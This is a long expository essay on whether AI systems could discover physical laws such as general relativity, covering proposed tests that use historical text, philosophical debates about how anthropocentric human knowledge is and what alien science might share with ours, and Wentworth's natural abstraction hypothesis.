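The search is easy once someone has made the table, and people who already knew the answer gave BACON the right quantities. Astronomers see points of light moving across the sky from a planet that is itself moving, and they have to infer distances from the Sun. Kepler had to accept that planets orbit the Sun before he could fill in the table's two columns.

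Later systems search more widely but still rely on such choices. SINDy looks for a formula that uses only a few terms from a list of candidates, such as a position, a speed or the square of a speed, so it can't find a law whose terms are missing from the list. AI Feynman, which recovered equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, checks whether units match and looks for symmetries.

In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and their larger moons. They trained a neural network to calculate the force F_ij that each body j exerts on each body i, and obtained the acceleration of body i from

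a_i = (1/m_i) Σ_j F_ij, with F_ij = −F_ji.

The network had to learn the force and the masses m_i together. A search through possible formulas then found that the force is proportional to the product of the masses and to 1/r². This is a better result than the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues produced, because the researchers had built in the two equations above, which are Newton's second and third laws of motion. They had also built in that the force doesn't depend on where the solar system is or which way it faces. That left one unknown function, which the network found without being given any of the masses. The positions came from NASA's tables, which astronomers calculate from the known laws and fit to observations, so the astronomers had already turned telescope readings into clean coordinates.

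These systems have produced new formulas as well as old ones. Shalyt and colleagues mention one that estimates the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. A machine that can choose sensible quantities, or get them from people, may therefore be able to reconstruct many higher-level laws. But general relativity required physicists to change the quantities themselves, replacing the force of gravity with the shape of spacetime.

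### An Einstein test

Machines can learn from human records instead of starting with raw observation. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in 2026 training a model on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Shalyt and colleagues recommend tests like this and cite *Machina Mirabilis* as a recent attempt.

Five other researchers described a more general test in May 2026. A panel of experts would choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and collect everything known before it for the machine to study. The panel would then describe the problem that scientists of the time faced, without hinting at the solution. The machine could ask for experiments. If an experiment was possible at the time, a team would supply the result. If it wasn't, the machine could design its own and the team would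 carry it out. To pass, the machine would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. This procedure meets titotal's main objection, because the machine can get new evidence when the records run out. The researchers don't specify how much time and computing power to allow or how many breakthroughs a machine must repeat.

The choice of 1911 makes Hassabis's test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had published special relativity and, in 1907, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun bends starlight, but by only 0.83 arcseconds, because he hadn't yet allowed for the curvature of space. The completed theory predicts about twice as much. A machine with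 full records up to 1911 would therefore start with the most important physical idea, the link between gravity and acceleration. Its prediction for how much starlight bends would be a good sign of whether it had got further.

Examiners would also have to decide how to grade a near miss. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published relativistic theories of gravity that were simpler than Einstein's. They agreed with Newton's theory where that theory was accurate, but the second predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly in the wrong direction. A machine that produced such a theory would fail the test despite having done first-rate physics.

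### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have trained several language models only on old text. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 learned from text written up to 1900, TypewriterLM from text up to 1913, and Talkie from text up to 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM and compares the three models on two sets of school science questions. Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25 percent. Luo and colleagues also took versions of the models trained to follow instructions and asked them about historical events from before each model's cutoff. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and some correct information beyond what the question contained.

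| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | not tested |

GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM did about as well as guessing on the harder questions. The questions' modern English may explain some of the gap between them and the modern model. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in an older style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent and the modern model's fell from 66 to 54. But if a model struggles with school science, its failure to find general relativity is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do with the same records.

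The training cutoff also limits what each model can be used to test. Talkie's training text runs to 1930, long after newspapers reported the eclipse measurements that made Einstein famous, so it can't show whether a machine would find general relativity. GPT-1900's text stops before special relativity, so it could only be tested on an earlier problem. TypewriterLM has a suitable cutoff but probably lacks the right texts. Its 54 billion tokens are in English, nearly 98 percent of them from books at Harvard, and the only dedicated collection of scientific papers, from the Royal Society, makes up 0.13 percent. Einstein published his work on relativity in German, and the mathematician Bernhard Riemann, whose geometry he needed, also published in German.

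Later text can also leak into the training data, which would make a success as hard to interpret as a failure. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to the library's catalogue, which can list a journal volume under the year the journal first appeared. A volume from the 1960s can therefore end up in the training data if its journal began before 1913. Even on a lenient count, leaks affected less than 1 percent of later events, but they are especially serious for a physics test because physicists publish in long-running journals.

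Later knowledge can also get in when a model is trained to hold a conversation. GPT-1900 learned to converse from answers that a modern language model had written freely, and such answers may carry later ideas even if they mention no later facts. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only answers whose words, apart from common function words, appear in a source from before 1913. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 doesn't reliably keep out what it learned about later years, so such instructions aren't an alternative.

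Fixing both problems at once will be hard. A more capable model needs more text, and the supply of text from before 1911 is limited. Luo and colleagues also expect leaks to become harder to control as models grow. Talkie, which trained on 260 billion tokens, could name the US president of 1936.

### Can a language model make the jump?

Some researchers expect language models to fail the test for a deeper reason than size. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind starts from Einstein's diagram of how a scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences, and compares these with experience. Zahavy argues that language models can make the deductions but can't make the jump.

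He relies on the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. *Deduction* applies a rule to a case to get a result, as when someone uses Newton's laws to calculate where a ball will land. *Induction* infers a rule from many cases and their results. *Abduction* invents an explanation for a surprising result, as when astronomers proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's odd orbit.

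Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory had almost no errors to learn from. Mercury was the only known exception, and a system trained to reduce its errors would have added a planet to its model before it changed its description of space and time. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it needs axioms. In Zahavy's view, Einstein found them in 1907 by imagining what a falling person would feel. Someone falling from a roof feels no gravity, and someone in a box that accelerates through empty space sees objects drop to the floor just as on Earth. Zahavy thinks a language model can't do this, because it has only words and no experience of falling.

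Zahavy concedes that a modern language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even have saved Einstein time. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to find the mistake, and Zahavy expects that a system that tried dropping one assumption after another could find it too. Since Einstein's 1907 idea was in print by 1911, Zahavy's argument gives no strong reason to expect a capable language model to fail Hassabis's test.

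His claim that there was no signal in the data is also open to question. In Newton's theory, a body's inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Nothing in the theory requires the two to be equal, yet Loránd Eötvös had found that they agree to about one part in a billion. If the ratio could have been anything, each new material that shows such agreement is a coincidence of about 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. A learner that favors short descriptions would tend to remove that coincidence. It could do so by adding a law that the two masses are always equal, so the data alone don't lead to curved spacetime. But Einstein began with the same fact, and in a passage Zahavy quotes, he says his idea gave it a deep meaning.

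Mercury's orbit also helped Einstein reject wrong versions of general relativity, although it did not suggest the theory to him. By 1911 astronomers had searched for the proposed planet Vulcan during several eclipses without finding it, but many thought dust near the Sun might explain the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Einstein's 1913 theory gave the wrong figure for the discrepancy, which was one of his reasons for abandoning it. In November 1915 his new theory gave the right figure, which convinced him that he had succeeded.

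The argument is weakest where it moves from how Einstein made the jump to how anyone must make it. Zahavy offers one case and no experiment on language models. Students learn the idea of the accelerating box from a few sentences, so words can convey it, though understanding an idea is easier than having it first. A machine could also reach the idea by systematically listing rival explanations, without feeling anything. One of titotal's rival explanations for the falling apple was that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, which is the same idea as Einstein's box.

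Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmark asks the solver to infer a hidden rule from a few examples. Zahavy himself says this requires an abductive leap, and language models now solve most of the original puzzles. He replies that the puzzles don't involve physical sensation, but this narrows his claim considerably.

His remedy is to give AI systems interactive simulations where they can try things such as cutting a lift's cable. This could help a machine notice that falling objects float relative to one another. It is less clear how a simulation could lead the machine to the decisive step, which was to assume that the likeness between gravity and acceleration extends to light and clocks. A simulation shows only what its designers or training data put into it, and one that covers everyday life does not show how gravity affects light.

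### Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

Shalyt and colleagues agree with Zahavy that Einstein worked from principles and looked for evidence afterwards, but they don't think AI lacks creativity. They point to two recent results in mathematics. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. These results are good evidence that language models can come up with ideas no expert had, but weaker evidence about physics, where questions can't be settled by proof. Zahavy also limits his claim about simulated experience to the physical sciences.

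Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three groups: new predictions and devices; new laws, such as Kepler's; and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity and calculus. They credit AI with discoveries in the first two groups but none in the third. They also think the field is moving in the wrong direction. Human astronomers could predict eclipses long before they had laws of motion, while the best-known AI systems have gone from finding formulas, as BACON did, to predicting protein structures and weather without formulas.

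They accept that this history is approximate and reflects what people chose to build. A team that wants better forecasts has little reason to ask for a theory as well. The lack of new principles from AI is also weaker evidence than it seems, because human physicists have produced few in recent decades. Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining theories may be too complicated, or impossible to test.

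Shalyt and colleagues think AI lacks judgement. A machine can easily generate new ideas, but somebody has to estimate which would be worth years of work. Leading physicists do this partly by instinct and rarely write down how, so language models have little text to learn it from. Training also pushes the models towards answers that most experts would accept, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first. This is a plausible account of current models, but it depends on how people train them, which could change. Shalyt and colleagues suggest building systems that keep working on an unpopular idea, and software that lets a machine propose temporary axioms, calculate what follows and revise them when they lead to contradictions.

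They also warn against assuming that a simple law always exists. Where events at one scale depend heavily on the details of another, as with the electrons in many materials, accurate prediction without a theory may be the best anyone can get. Protein folding could be such a case, or it could follow a simple law that nobody has noticed.

Shalyt and colleagues propose another test besides Hassabis's, which is to put AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether they can find the laws. The answers can't leak in through the training text, because no book describes laws that a researcher has just made up. A model trained on modern text would still start with what physicists have written about how to look for laws, including which quantities to measure first.

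## What makes human knowledge anthropocentric

Physicists first measured quantities that people can see or feel, such as length, weight and warmth. A machine that learns physics from books therefore inherits choices that suited human bodies. Whether this matters depends on which of three meanings of *anthropocentric* (centred on humans) applies.

Knowledge can be anthropocentric because its subject is people. For example, a healthy human body has a temperature of about 37 °C. This is as objective as any other fact, and an alien with a thermometer could check it.

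Knowledge can also be anthropocentric in its concepts. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so botany alone can't tell anyone whether a poppy is a weed. "Solid to the touch" depends on how hard and how long a hand presses. Silly Putty bounces when it hits the floor, but it spreads into a puddle if someone leaves it overnight. Engineers deal with such materials by using the Deborah number,

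De = (time the material takes to relax) / (time over which someone observes it).

The Deborah number (De) is the time a material takes to relax divided by the time over which it is observed. A material behaves like a solid if De is much larger than 1 and like a liquid if De is much smaller than 1. The ratio keeps what was useful in the word "solid" and makes the human observation time an explicit number, which a faster or slower observer can replace with its own.

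Finally, knowledge can be anthropocentric because people study what matters to them. Anyone could discover which fungi attack wheat and describe them without mentioning people, but libraries hold far more about the diseases of wheat than about those of grasses nobody eats.

### Elements, seconds, plants and chess

The periodic table seems to owe very little to human nature. It orders the elements by the number of protons in the nucleus, and chemistry is the same throughout the universe, according to Chemistry World's *Science among the stars*. But most copies also give each element's average atomic weight, and some of these averages depend on where the element is found. Argon's is 39.95 on Earth, because nearly all the argon in the air is argon-40, which comes from radioactive potassium in rocks. In the Sun it is about 36.3, because most of the argon there is the lighter argon-36. Chemists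 choose the Earth's figure because their samples come from the Earth, and any chemist living here, human or not, would make the same choice.

The second began as 1/86,400 of an average day, a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and on an ancient habit of counting in sixties. Since 1967 the official second has been 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in caesium-133. Anyone with caesium can reproduce it, but physicists chose that number to match the older second. The unit therefore still reflects our planet and history, but this matters little, because a machine with a different unit of time only has to multiply by a constant.

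A map of edible plants combines botany with facts about human digestion. Cows live on grass, which people can't digest, so whether a plant is edible depends on the animal eating it. A robot that runs on electricity doesn't need the plants as food, but if its job is to keep lost hikers alive, it needs the map more than it needs the periodic table.

People invented the rules of chess, but what follows from the rules is mathematics. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which gives 400 positions after one move each. Opening books discuss only a few of these at length. Some of what they say is true for every player, such as that a sequence of moves loses a piece by force. But when a book recommends a risky opening because it gives good practical chances, the advice relies on opponents who get tired and overlook things, so a machine that plays only other machines can ignore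 it.

### Colour

The philosopher David Hilbert argued in *Color and Color Perception* (1987) that a concept can depend on human nature and still pick out something real. He identified an object's colour with its *reflectance*, the share of light that its surface reflects at each wavelength. A tomato has the same reflectance in the dark, and would have it even if there were no people. The sorting of reflectances into groups such as red and green depends on human nature.

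The eye's three types of colour receptor do the first part of this sorting. Let I(λ) be the light falling on a surface at wavelength λ, R(λ) the surface's reflectance, and Sᵢ(λ) the sensitivity of receptor type i. The signal from that type is

cᵢ = ∫ I(λ) R(λ) Sᵢ(λ) dλ, for i = 1, 2, 3.

Measuring a surface's reflectance every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 gives 31 numbers, which the eye reduces to three signals. Many different surfaces therefore look the same. Two fabrics can match in daylight and look different under a shop's lamps, because changing the light's spectrum, I(λ), changes the three signals by different amounts for each fabric. In Hilbert's view, the fabrics had different colours all along, and people couldn't see the difference in daylight.

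Larry Hardin, another philosopher, concluded that colour is subjective because very different reflectances can all look green and people disagree about which shade is the purest green. Putnam (1992), in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, answers that temperature also covers many different physical states, yet no physicist thinks it is unreal. He adds that despite the disagreement about the purest green, many surfaces are clearly green and many clearly aren't. He also cites Jonathan Westphal's proposal that green surfaces share a fairly simple property, which is reflecting little red light compared with light of other colours.

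A machine can use the concept without settling this dispute. If it measures all 31 numbers and has the three sensitivity curves, it can calculate the eye's signals and learn which ones people call green. A machine with only an infrared camera can't do this. It could read that ripe tomatoes are red and accept it as true, but it would need another sign of ripeness to sort them.

### An argument that human knowledge won't suit a machine

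People who doubt that human knowledge would be much use to a machine can argue as follows:

1. Human concepts fit human senses, human size and human needs.
2. A machine has different senses, a different size and different needs.
3. Concepts that fit one kind of being serve a different kind badly.
4. Therefore much human knowledge would be useless to a machine, or badly framed for it.

When the knowledge is about people, the argument usually fails at the second premise. A nursing robot has no body temperature to maintain, but it needs to know human medicine to do its job. The argument succeeds only if the machine's work has nothing to do with people. For example, a probe that mines asteroids and never carries passengers could do without nearly all of medicine.

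When the concepts are human, the conclusion depends on the third premise. That premise is false for the second as a unit of time, because a machine can convert seconds into another unit with one multiplication. For colour, it is false if the machine has the right instruments, but true for the infrared tomato sorter. The best support for the premise comes from words that describe and judge at once, such as "cruel". Putnam reports an argument by Iris Murdoch and John McDowell that nobody can state what "cruel" describes without using that word or a similar one. Someone who studied the word without sharing the concerns behind it could predict that people would apply it to torture, but would be baffled when they called an apparent kindness a subtle form of cruelty.

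If Murdoch and McDowell are right, no formula will translate "cruel" for a machine the way the formula above translates "green". A machine might still learn to use the word from a very large number of examples, and testing it on new cases would show whether it had. Even if it failed, the concept would be hard for it to acquire but still useful, since a machine that looked after children would badly need it.

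The first premise fails when human interests determine only which subjects people study. For example, a description of a wheat fungus in terms of spores and temperatures doesn't rely on concepts suited specifically to people, so a machine can use it unchanged. But because of this bias in subjects, the machine will find little about fungi on wild grasses and will have to study them itself.

### What any investigator could share

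The British philosopher Bernard Williams tried to describe what would remain of our knowledge if we removed everything peculiar to humans. In *Descartes* (1978), he called this the *absolute conception* of the world, a description that any competent investigators could reach, however much their senses and culture differed from ours.

Williams arrived at the idea by asking what knowledge requires. If two people describe the world differently and both have knowledge, there must be some wider account of the world that explains how both descriptions can be right. In Putnam's illustration, Elmer stands on a hill and Ermintrude stands below, and each looks tiny to the other. A person of height h at a distance d spans an angle of about h/d, which is 0.2 degrees for someone 1.7 metres tall at 500 metres. Anyone who knows the heights, the distance and the laws of optics can work out both views, and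 neither person has to be wrong. As an essay in New Humanist explains, Williams thought that if we couldn't conceive of such an account for the world as a whole, we couldn't claim to know what is there "anyway". Descartes had relied on God to guarantee that people could reach this account, and Williams asked whether the idea could survive without God.

Williams treated dependence on human nature as a matter of degree. Reviewing a book by Putnam in the London Review of Books in 1991, he described the moon as a body of a certain shape whose surface reflects more light in some places than in others, as looking like a man's face, and as looking like your Uncle Henry. All of these are human descriptions, but understanding the last one takes much more local experience than understanding the first.

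Putnam's main objection is to the idea that different investigators would *converge*, or come to agree. Putnam (2001), in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'*, points out that two beings agree only if they believe the same thing, which depends on what their words and thoughts refer to. But Williams held that nobody could define reference in the terms of physics, and he took seriously W. V. Quine's argument that reference is never fully fixed. Quine claimed that no fact settles whether "Tabitha", his cat's name, refers to the cat or to the whole universe minus the cat, provided that an interpreter adjusts the meanings of all the other words to match. If so, people and aliens agree about physics only relative to somebody's way of translating them, and the absolute conception would still depend on a local point of view.

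Williams (2000) had already replied to an earlier version of this objection in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, saying he never claimed that the absolute conception would include an account of how words refer to things. Putnam answered that this misses the point, because Williams needs the notion of reference to explain what "absolute" means. Putnam also assumed that Williams wanted the absolute conception to describe everything, and called it a fantasy that any single vocabulary could. His example was that nobody can define supply and demand in the language of physics, so a physicist can't explain how they are related.

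Putnam's objection is a serious problem for the view that physics could describe the whole world, including the people who describe it. It is less serious for the comparison between the moon and Uncle Henry, and the question about machines requires only that comparison. Even Quine's puzzle makes no practical difference here, because a robot that took "Tabitha" to mean everything except the cat, and reinterpreted its other words to match, would still put the food in front of the same cat.

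Williams also denied that the absolute conception would be better than more local descriptions. He thought it would help little with most human activities, or with understanding what people are trying to do. A machine that works among people is in much the same position, since it could have a physics that any alien would accept and still not know why a customer was offended.

### Would aliens have our science?

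Two essays in Edward Regis's collection *Extraterrestrials* (1985) give opposite answers about how much science aliens would share with us. Rescher, in *Extraterrestrial Science*, treats science as an interaction between nature and those who investigate it, so the investigators' bodies and societies affect the result. He rejects the argument that there must be one science because there is one world. Rescher (1987), in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, expects alien science to differ from ours in how it is formulated, which subjects it covers (what this section has called selection) and which concepts it uses. He still thinks human science describes something real, in a characteristically human way.

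A difference in formulation can be smaller than it looks. Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, notes that Newton's mechanics doesn't have to treat mass as a basic quantity alongside length and time. By Newton's law, a body of mass M causes an acceleration a = GM/r² at distance r. If G is set to 1, then

M = a r²,

and anyone can measure mass in cubic metres per second squared. Human astronomers do something similar. They usually work with the product GM, which for the Earth is 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s², because they can measure it far more precisely than the Earth's mass in kilograms.

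Swartz also mentions the two versions of quantum mechanics from the 1920s, one based on waves and the other on tables of numbers called matrices. He suggests that a civilisation with only one of them might not recognise the other as physics, or even as mathematics. This is a real problem for anyone who receives a radio message from strangers, but physicists soon proved that the two versions make the same predictions. A civilisation that learned to translate between them would find that the other civilisation's theory was equivalent to its own.

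Concepts could differ more deeply. Keaton (2017), in *Science is indeed special*, imagines microscopic beings on a cold, dark planet who can see single photons and feel single atoms. Everything they notice happens in sudden, unpredictable jumps, so they don't think of time as flowing smoothly. They could still discover smooth time by counting random events. If they counted about a million independent events in each interval, the totals would typically vary by only about a thousand, or 0.1 percent, which makes a fairly steady clock. Humans started with a world that looks smooth and discovered the jumps in the twentieth century. Different senses may therefore change the order of discoveries more than the discoveries themselves, although either species might stop before discovering what the other started with.

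In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expects aliens to think much as we do. He gives two reasons but admits that his arguments are "very weak".

One reason is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. No mind could store every possible state of even a street scene, and a mind that treated each state as new could never learn from experience. Minsky concludes that a mind has to divide a scene into objects that stay roughly the same, and look for causes that link its actions to changes in those objects. He thinks it also needs goals to manage its time.

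Minsky's other reason is that there are very few simple ideas to find. He and his student Daniel Bobrow tested this on Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a strip of squares. A rule tells the machine what to write, whether to move left or right, and which internal state to enter next, depending on its present state and the symbol in front of it. In a common version with two symbols and n states, there are

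(4(n + 1))²ⁿ

possible machines, since each of the 2n rules has two symbols to write, two directions, and n states or a halt to choose from. That makes 64 machines with one state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three.

Minsky and Bobrow went through the first few thousand machines on their list. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most repeated the same steps for ever. All the machines that did anything interesting did the same thing, which was to make a row of symbols longer by one, again and again. Two rules are enough for this:

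- On a 1, leave it and move right.
- On a blank, write a 1 and move right.

If the machine starts at the left end of 111, it produces 1111, then 11111, and so on without end. Minsky regarded this as the seed of arithmetic. He expected any mind that searches through simple processes to find counting long before it found anything similar that worked differently.

Minsky also argued that nobody can change arithmetic only slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, subtracting 139 from both would make 6 equal to 0, and 4 + 5 would equal 3. Such systems work for 12-hour clocks, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, so Minsky goes too far when he calls them useless for keeping track of real things. But they don't work for counting sheep, because a shepherd could lose twelve and still get the same count.

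The search supports less than Minsky wanted. Adding one repeatedly is a small part of arithmetic, and he only suspected that objects, causes and goals are equally hard to avoid. Which processes count as simple also depends on the kind of machine. A Turing machine works along a row of symbols, so lengthening the row is one of the easiest things it can do. A search through small machines that work on pictures might find symmetry first. Theorists have proved that switching from one general-purpose computer to another changes the length of the shortest program for a task by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be larger than a program only a few rules long.

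Even simple ideas can take a long time to develop. Swartz points out that people took thousands of years to adopt a symbol for zero. He thinks an alien Newton is about as likely as an alien Beethoven. Minsky's argument is compatible with some of this, because he expected it to fail for complicated ideas, which can take many forms. He also allowed that it may apply only to early stages of mental evolution. Minsky and Rescher could therefore both be right, if aliens counted as we do but had a physics we could hardly follow.

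In *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), the physicist Daniel Whiteson and Andy Warner ask whether an alien civilisation would have the same laws of physics as we do (Big Think). They also ask whether technologically advanced aliens would do science at all (*What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, Literary Hub). In *Do aliens do physics?*, Whiteson (2026) considers that aliens may have developed technology without theories to explain it, and that they may understand time and causality differently. The history of the steam engine makes the first possibility somewhat plausible, but there is less room for trial and error in building a starship than there was in building the early steam engines that pumped water out of mines.

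Whiteson argues in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us* that if alien physics differs from ours, our theories are less objective and universal than we often believe. Hilbert's account of colour suggests treating objectivity and universality separately. Aliens with other eyes would have no word for green, so the concept isn't universal, but grass would still reflect little red light. In *Xenophilosophy and the Knowledge of Ourselves*, Asla (2017) quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Holmes Rolston III, that always being situated somewhere doesn't make our knowledge "situational". Alien physics would undermine ours only if it contradicted our predictions about the same events and was right.

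### How a language model differs from an alien

The aliens in these arguments developed separately from us and share only the physical world with us, whereas a language model learns from text that people wrote. It learns "weed", "green" and "second" along with the sentences that use them, and the conversions between human units from the same text. So Swartz's worry about strangers with no common language hardly applies to it.

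This weakens the second premise of the argument about machines. A language model has no eyes or hands, but most of its information about the world came through human ones. Companies also train it to be useful to people, which gives it tasks that depend on human needs. However, it can read more than any person could in a lifetime, and it has never had to lift anything, so some descriptions that suit it may not suit us.

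A language model also learns from what people chose to write down, so it has gaps where they wrote little. Its training data can include thousands of pages about chess openings and almost nothing about how a particular carpenter judges that a joint is tight, because the carpenter never wrote it down.

Data from cameras also reflects human senses and choices. Ordinary digital cameras record light through red, green and blue filters, which manufacturers chose to suit human colour vision, and people decided where to point the cameras. A system trained only on radar echoes would be closer to Rescher's aliens, but people would still have designed the radar and mostly pointed it at aircraft, ships and rain. Experiments can test whether separately trained systems form the same concepts despite such differences in their data.

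## Whether independent learners arrive at the same concepts

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), expects very different learners to settle on much the same concepts. He calls this the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, and in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) he divides it into three claims: (1) most physical systems affect distant things only through a small number of quantities; (2) those quantities are the ones people use in everyday thought and language; and (3) many kinds of learner, including some built quite differently from a brain, will find and use them too.

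A gear contains a vast number of atoms, for example, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth thinks chaos is one major reason so few details matter. In air, an error in a molecule's direction grows roughly 200-fold each time the molecule hits another. An error of one part in 10²⁰ therefore makes the molecule's direction unpredictable after about nine collisions, or around a nanosecond. In a sealed, insulated box, collisions don't change the number of molecules, their total energy or the box's volume, so these are nearly all that anyone outside can usefully know about the air.

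*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's work, distinguishes the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that a particular kind of mathematics describes them. Evidence that learners share abstractions doesn't automatically support the mathematical hypothesis, because they could agree for reasons the mathematics doesn't cover, such as having read the same books.

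### Natural latents

A *latent* is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a *natural latent* by two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world and Λ a summary. The first condition, *mediation*, is that the parts are independent of each other once someone knows the summary:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

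The second, *redundancy*, is that either part alone reveals the summary:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. A thermometer gives the same reading in any corner of the container, and for someone who knows the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one corner gives no further information about the motion in another.

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, and it lands heads with probability 0.6. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. Someone who doesn't know the bias can learn a lot about the second half from the first, since 300 heads in one suggest about 300 in the other. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because the typical error of an estimate from one half is

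√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022.

Either half is therefore enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.02. A single flip gives very little information about it, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing such data into a few large groups.

Whether 0.02 is close enough depends on which biases are possible. If the coin must be either fair or biased at 0.6, either half is enough to identify the bias correctly about 99 percent of the time. If the bias can be any number, 500 flips aren't enough to determine it exactly. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth makes redundancy hold better, because if the true bias is 0.6, the estimate from either half rounds to 0.6 about 98 percent of the time. But rounding also weakens mediation, because one half still contains some information about where the bias lies between 0.55 and 0.65, which helps predict the other half.

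Sometimes no natural latent exists. Tall fathers tend to have tall sons, partly because of shared genes, but nobody can work out those genes from one man's height. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the two parts have some quantity strictly in common and are otherwise independent.

### When one agent's concept translates into another's

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a summary that makes X₁ and X₂ independent, but the two summaries may be very different. They prove that Alice is guaranteed to be able to calculate her summary from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

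The proof starts from Bob's summary, which makes the parts independent and so must contain everything they have in common. If either part alone reveals Alice's summary, then her summary is something the parts have in common, so Bob's summary determines it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his summary, or X₂. A concept that follows from every summary he might choose must therefore follow from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

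The theorem also covers approximate cases. If mediation fails by ε_m bits and redundancy by ε_r bits, someone who knows Bob's summary is left with at most ε_m + 2ε_r bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin that could have any bias, where Alice cares only about whether a batch came out mostly heads. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other came out mostly heads. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

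The theorem doesn't show that Bob uses Alice's concept. If his summary is the raw list of the first 500 results, he could calculate the bias from it but may never have thought to. Wentworth and Lorell offer a less formal argument that he would use the concept. A natural latent is the smallest summary that makes the parts independent, so a learner with limited memory has a reason to prefer it. Minsky similarly expected limited resources to push any mind towards the concepts of objects and causes.

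The assumption that the agents make the same predictions is the most restrictive when Bob is an advanced machine. Suppose Bob films the thumb that flips the coin and can predict individual results. He and Alice no longer make the same predictions about the flips, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and Bob may have little use for the concept of bias. The agents can disagree about other things, so a machine that tracks molecules could still share our concept of temperature if it expects the same thermometer readings as we do. The agents also have to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and the theorem doesn't explain how they would come to agree on that division.

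### Disagreement among people

People have nearly identical brains, yet they often use different concepts. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader proposes separating the claim that some short summaries are useful from the claim that only one good set of them exists. Rival schools within a science are evidence for the first claim and against the second. Another reader mentions traditional Polynesian navigators, who tracked a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it didn't have to exist.

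Wentworth grants that needs affect which concepts people form. A tribe on a tropical island, for example, may never acquire the concept of snow. But he claims that no two natural concepts are arbitrarily close to each other, so two people who both have a concept of snow have the same one. He argues that this is how people can learn a word from a few examples, even though the number of conceivable meanings is enormous.

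That explains well why "snow" is easy to learn. But the navigators and the anthropologists both knew what an island was, and the difficulty was in the system of ideas that used it. A machine could similarly share most of our simple concepts but combine them in ways we find hard to follow.

### Fifty networks and a pendulum

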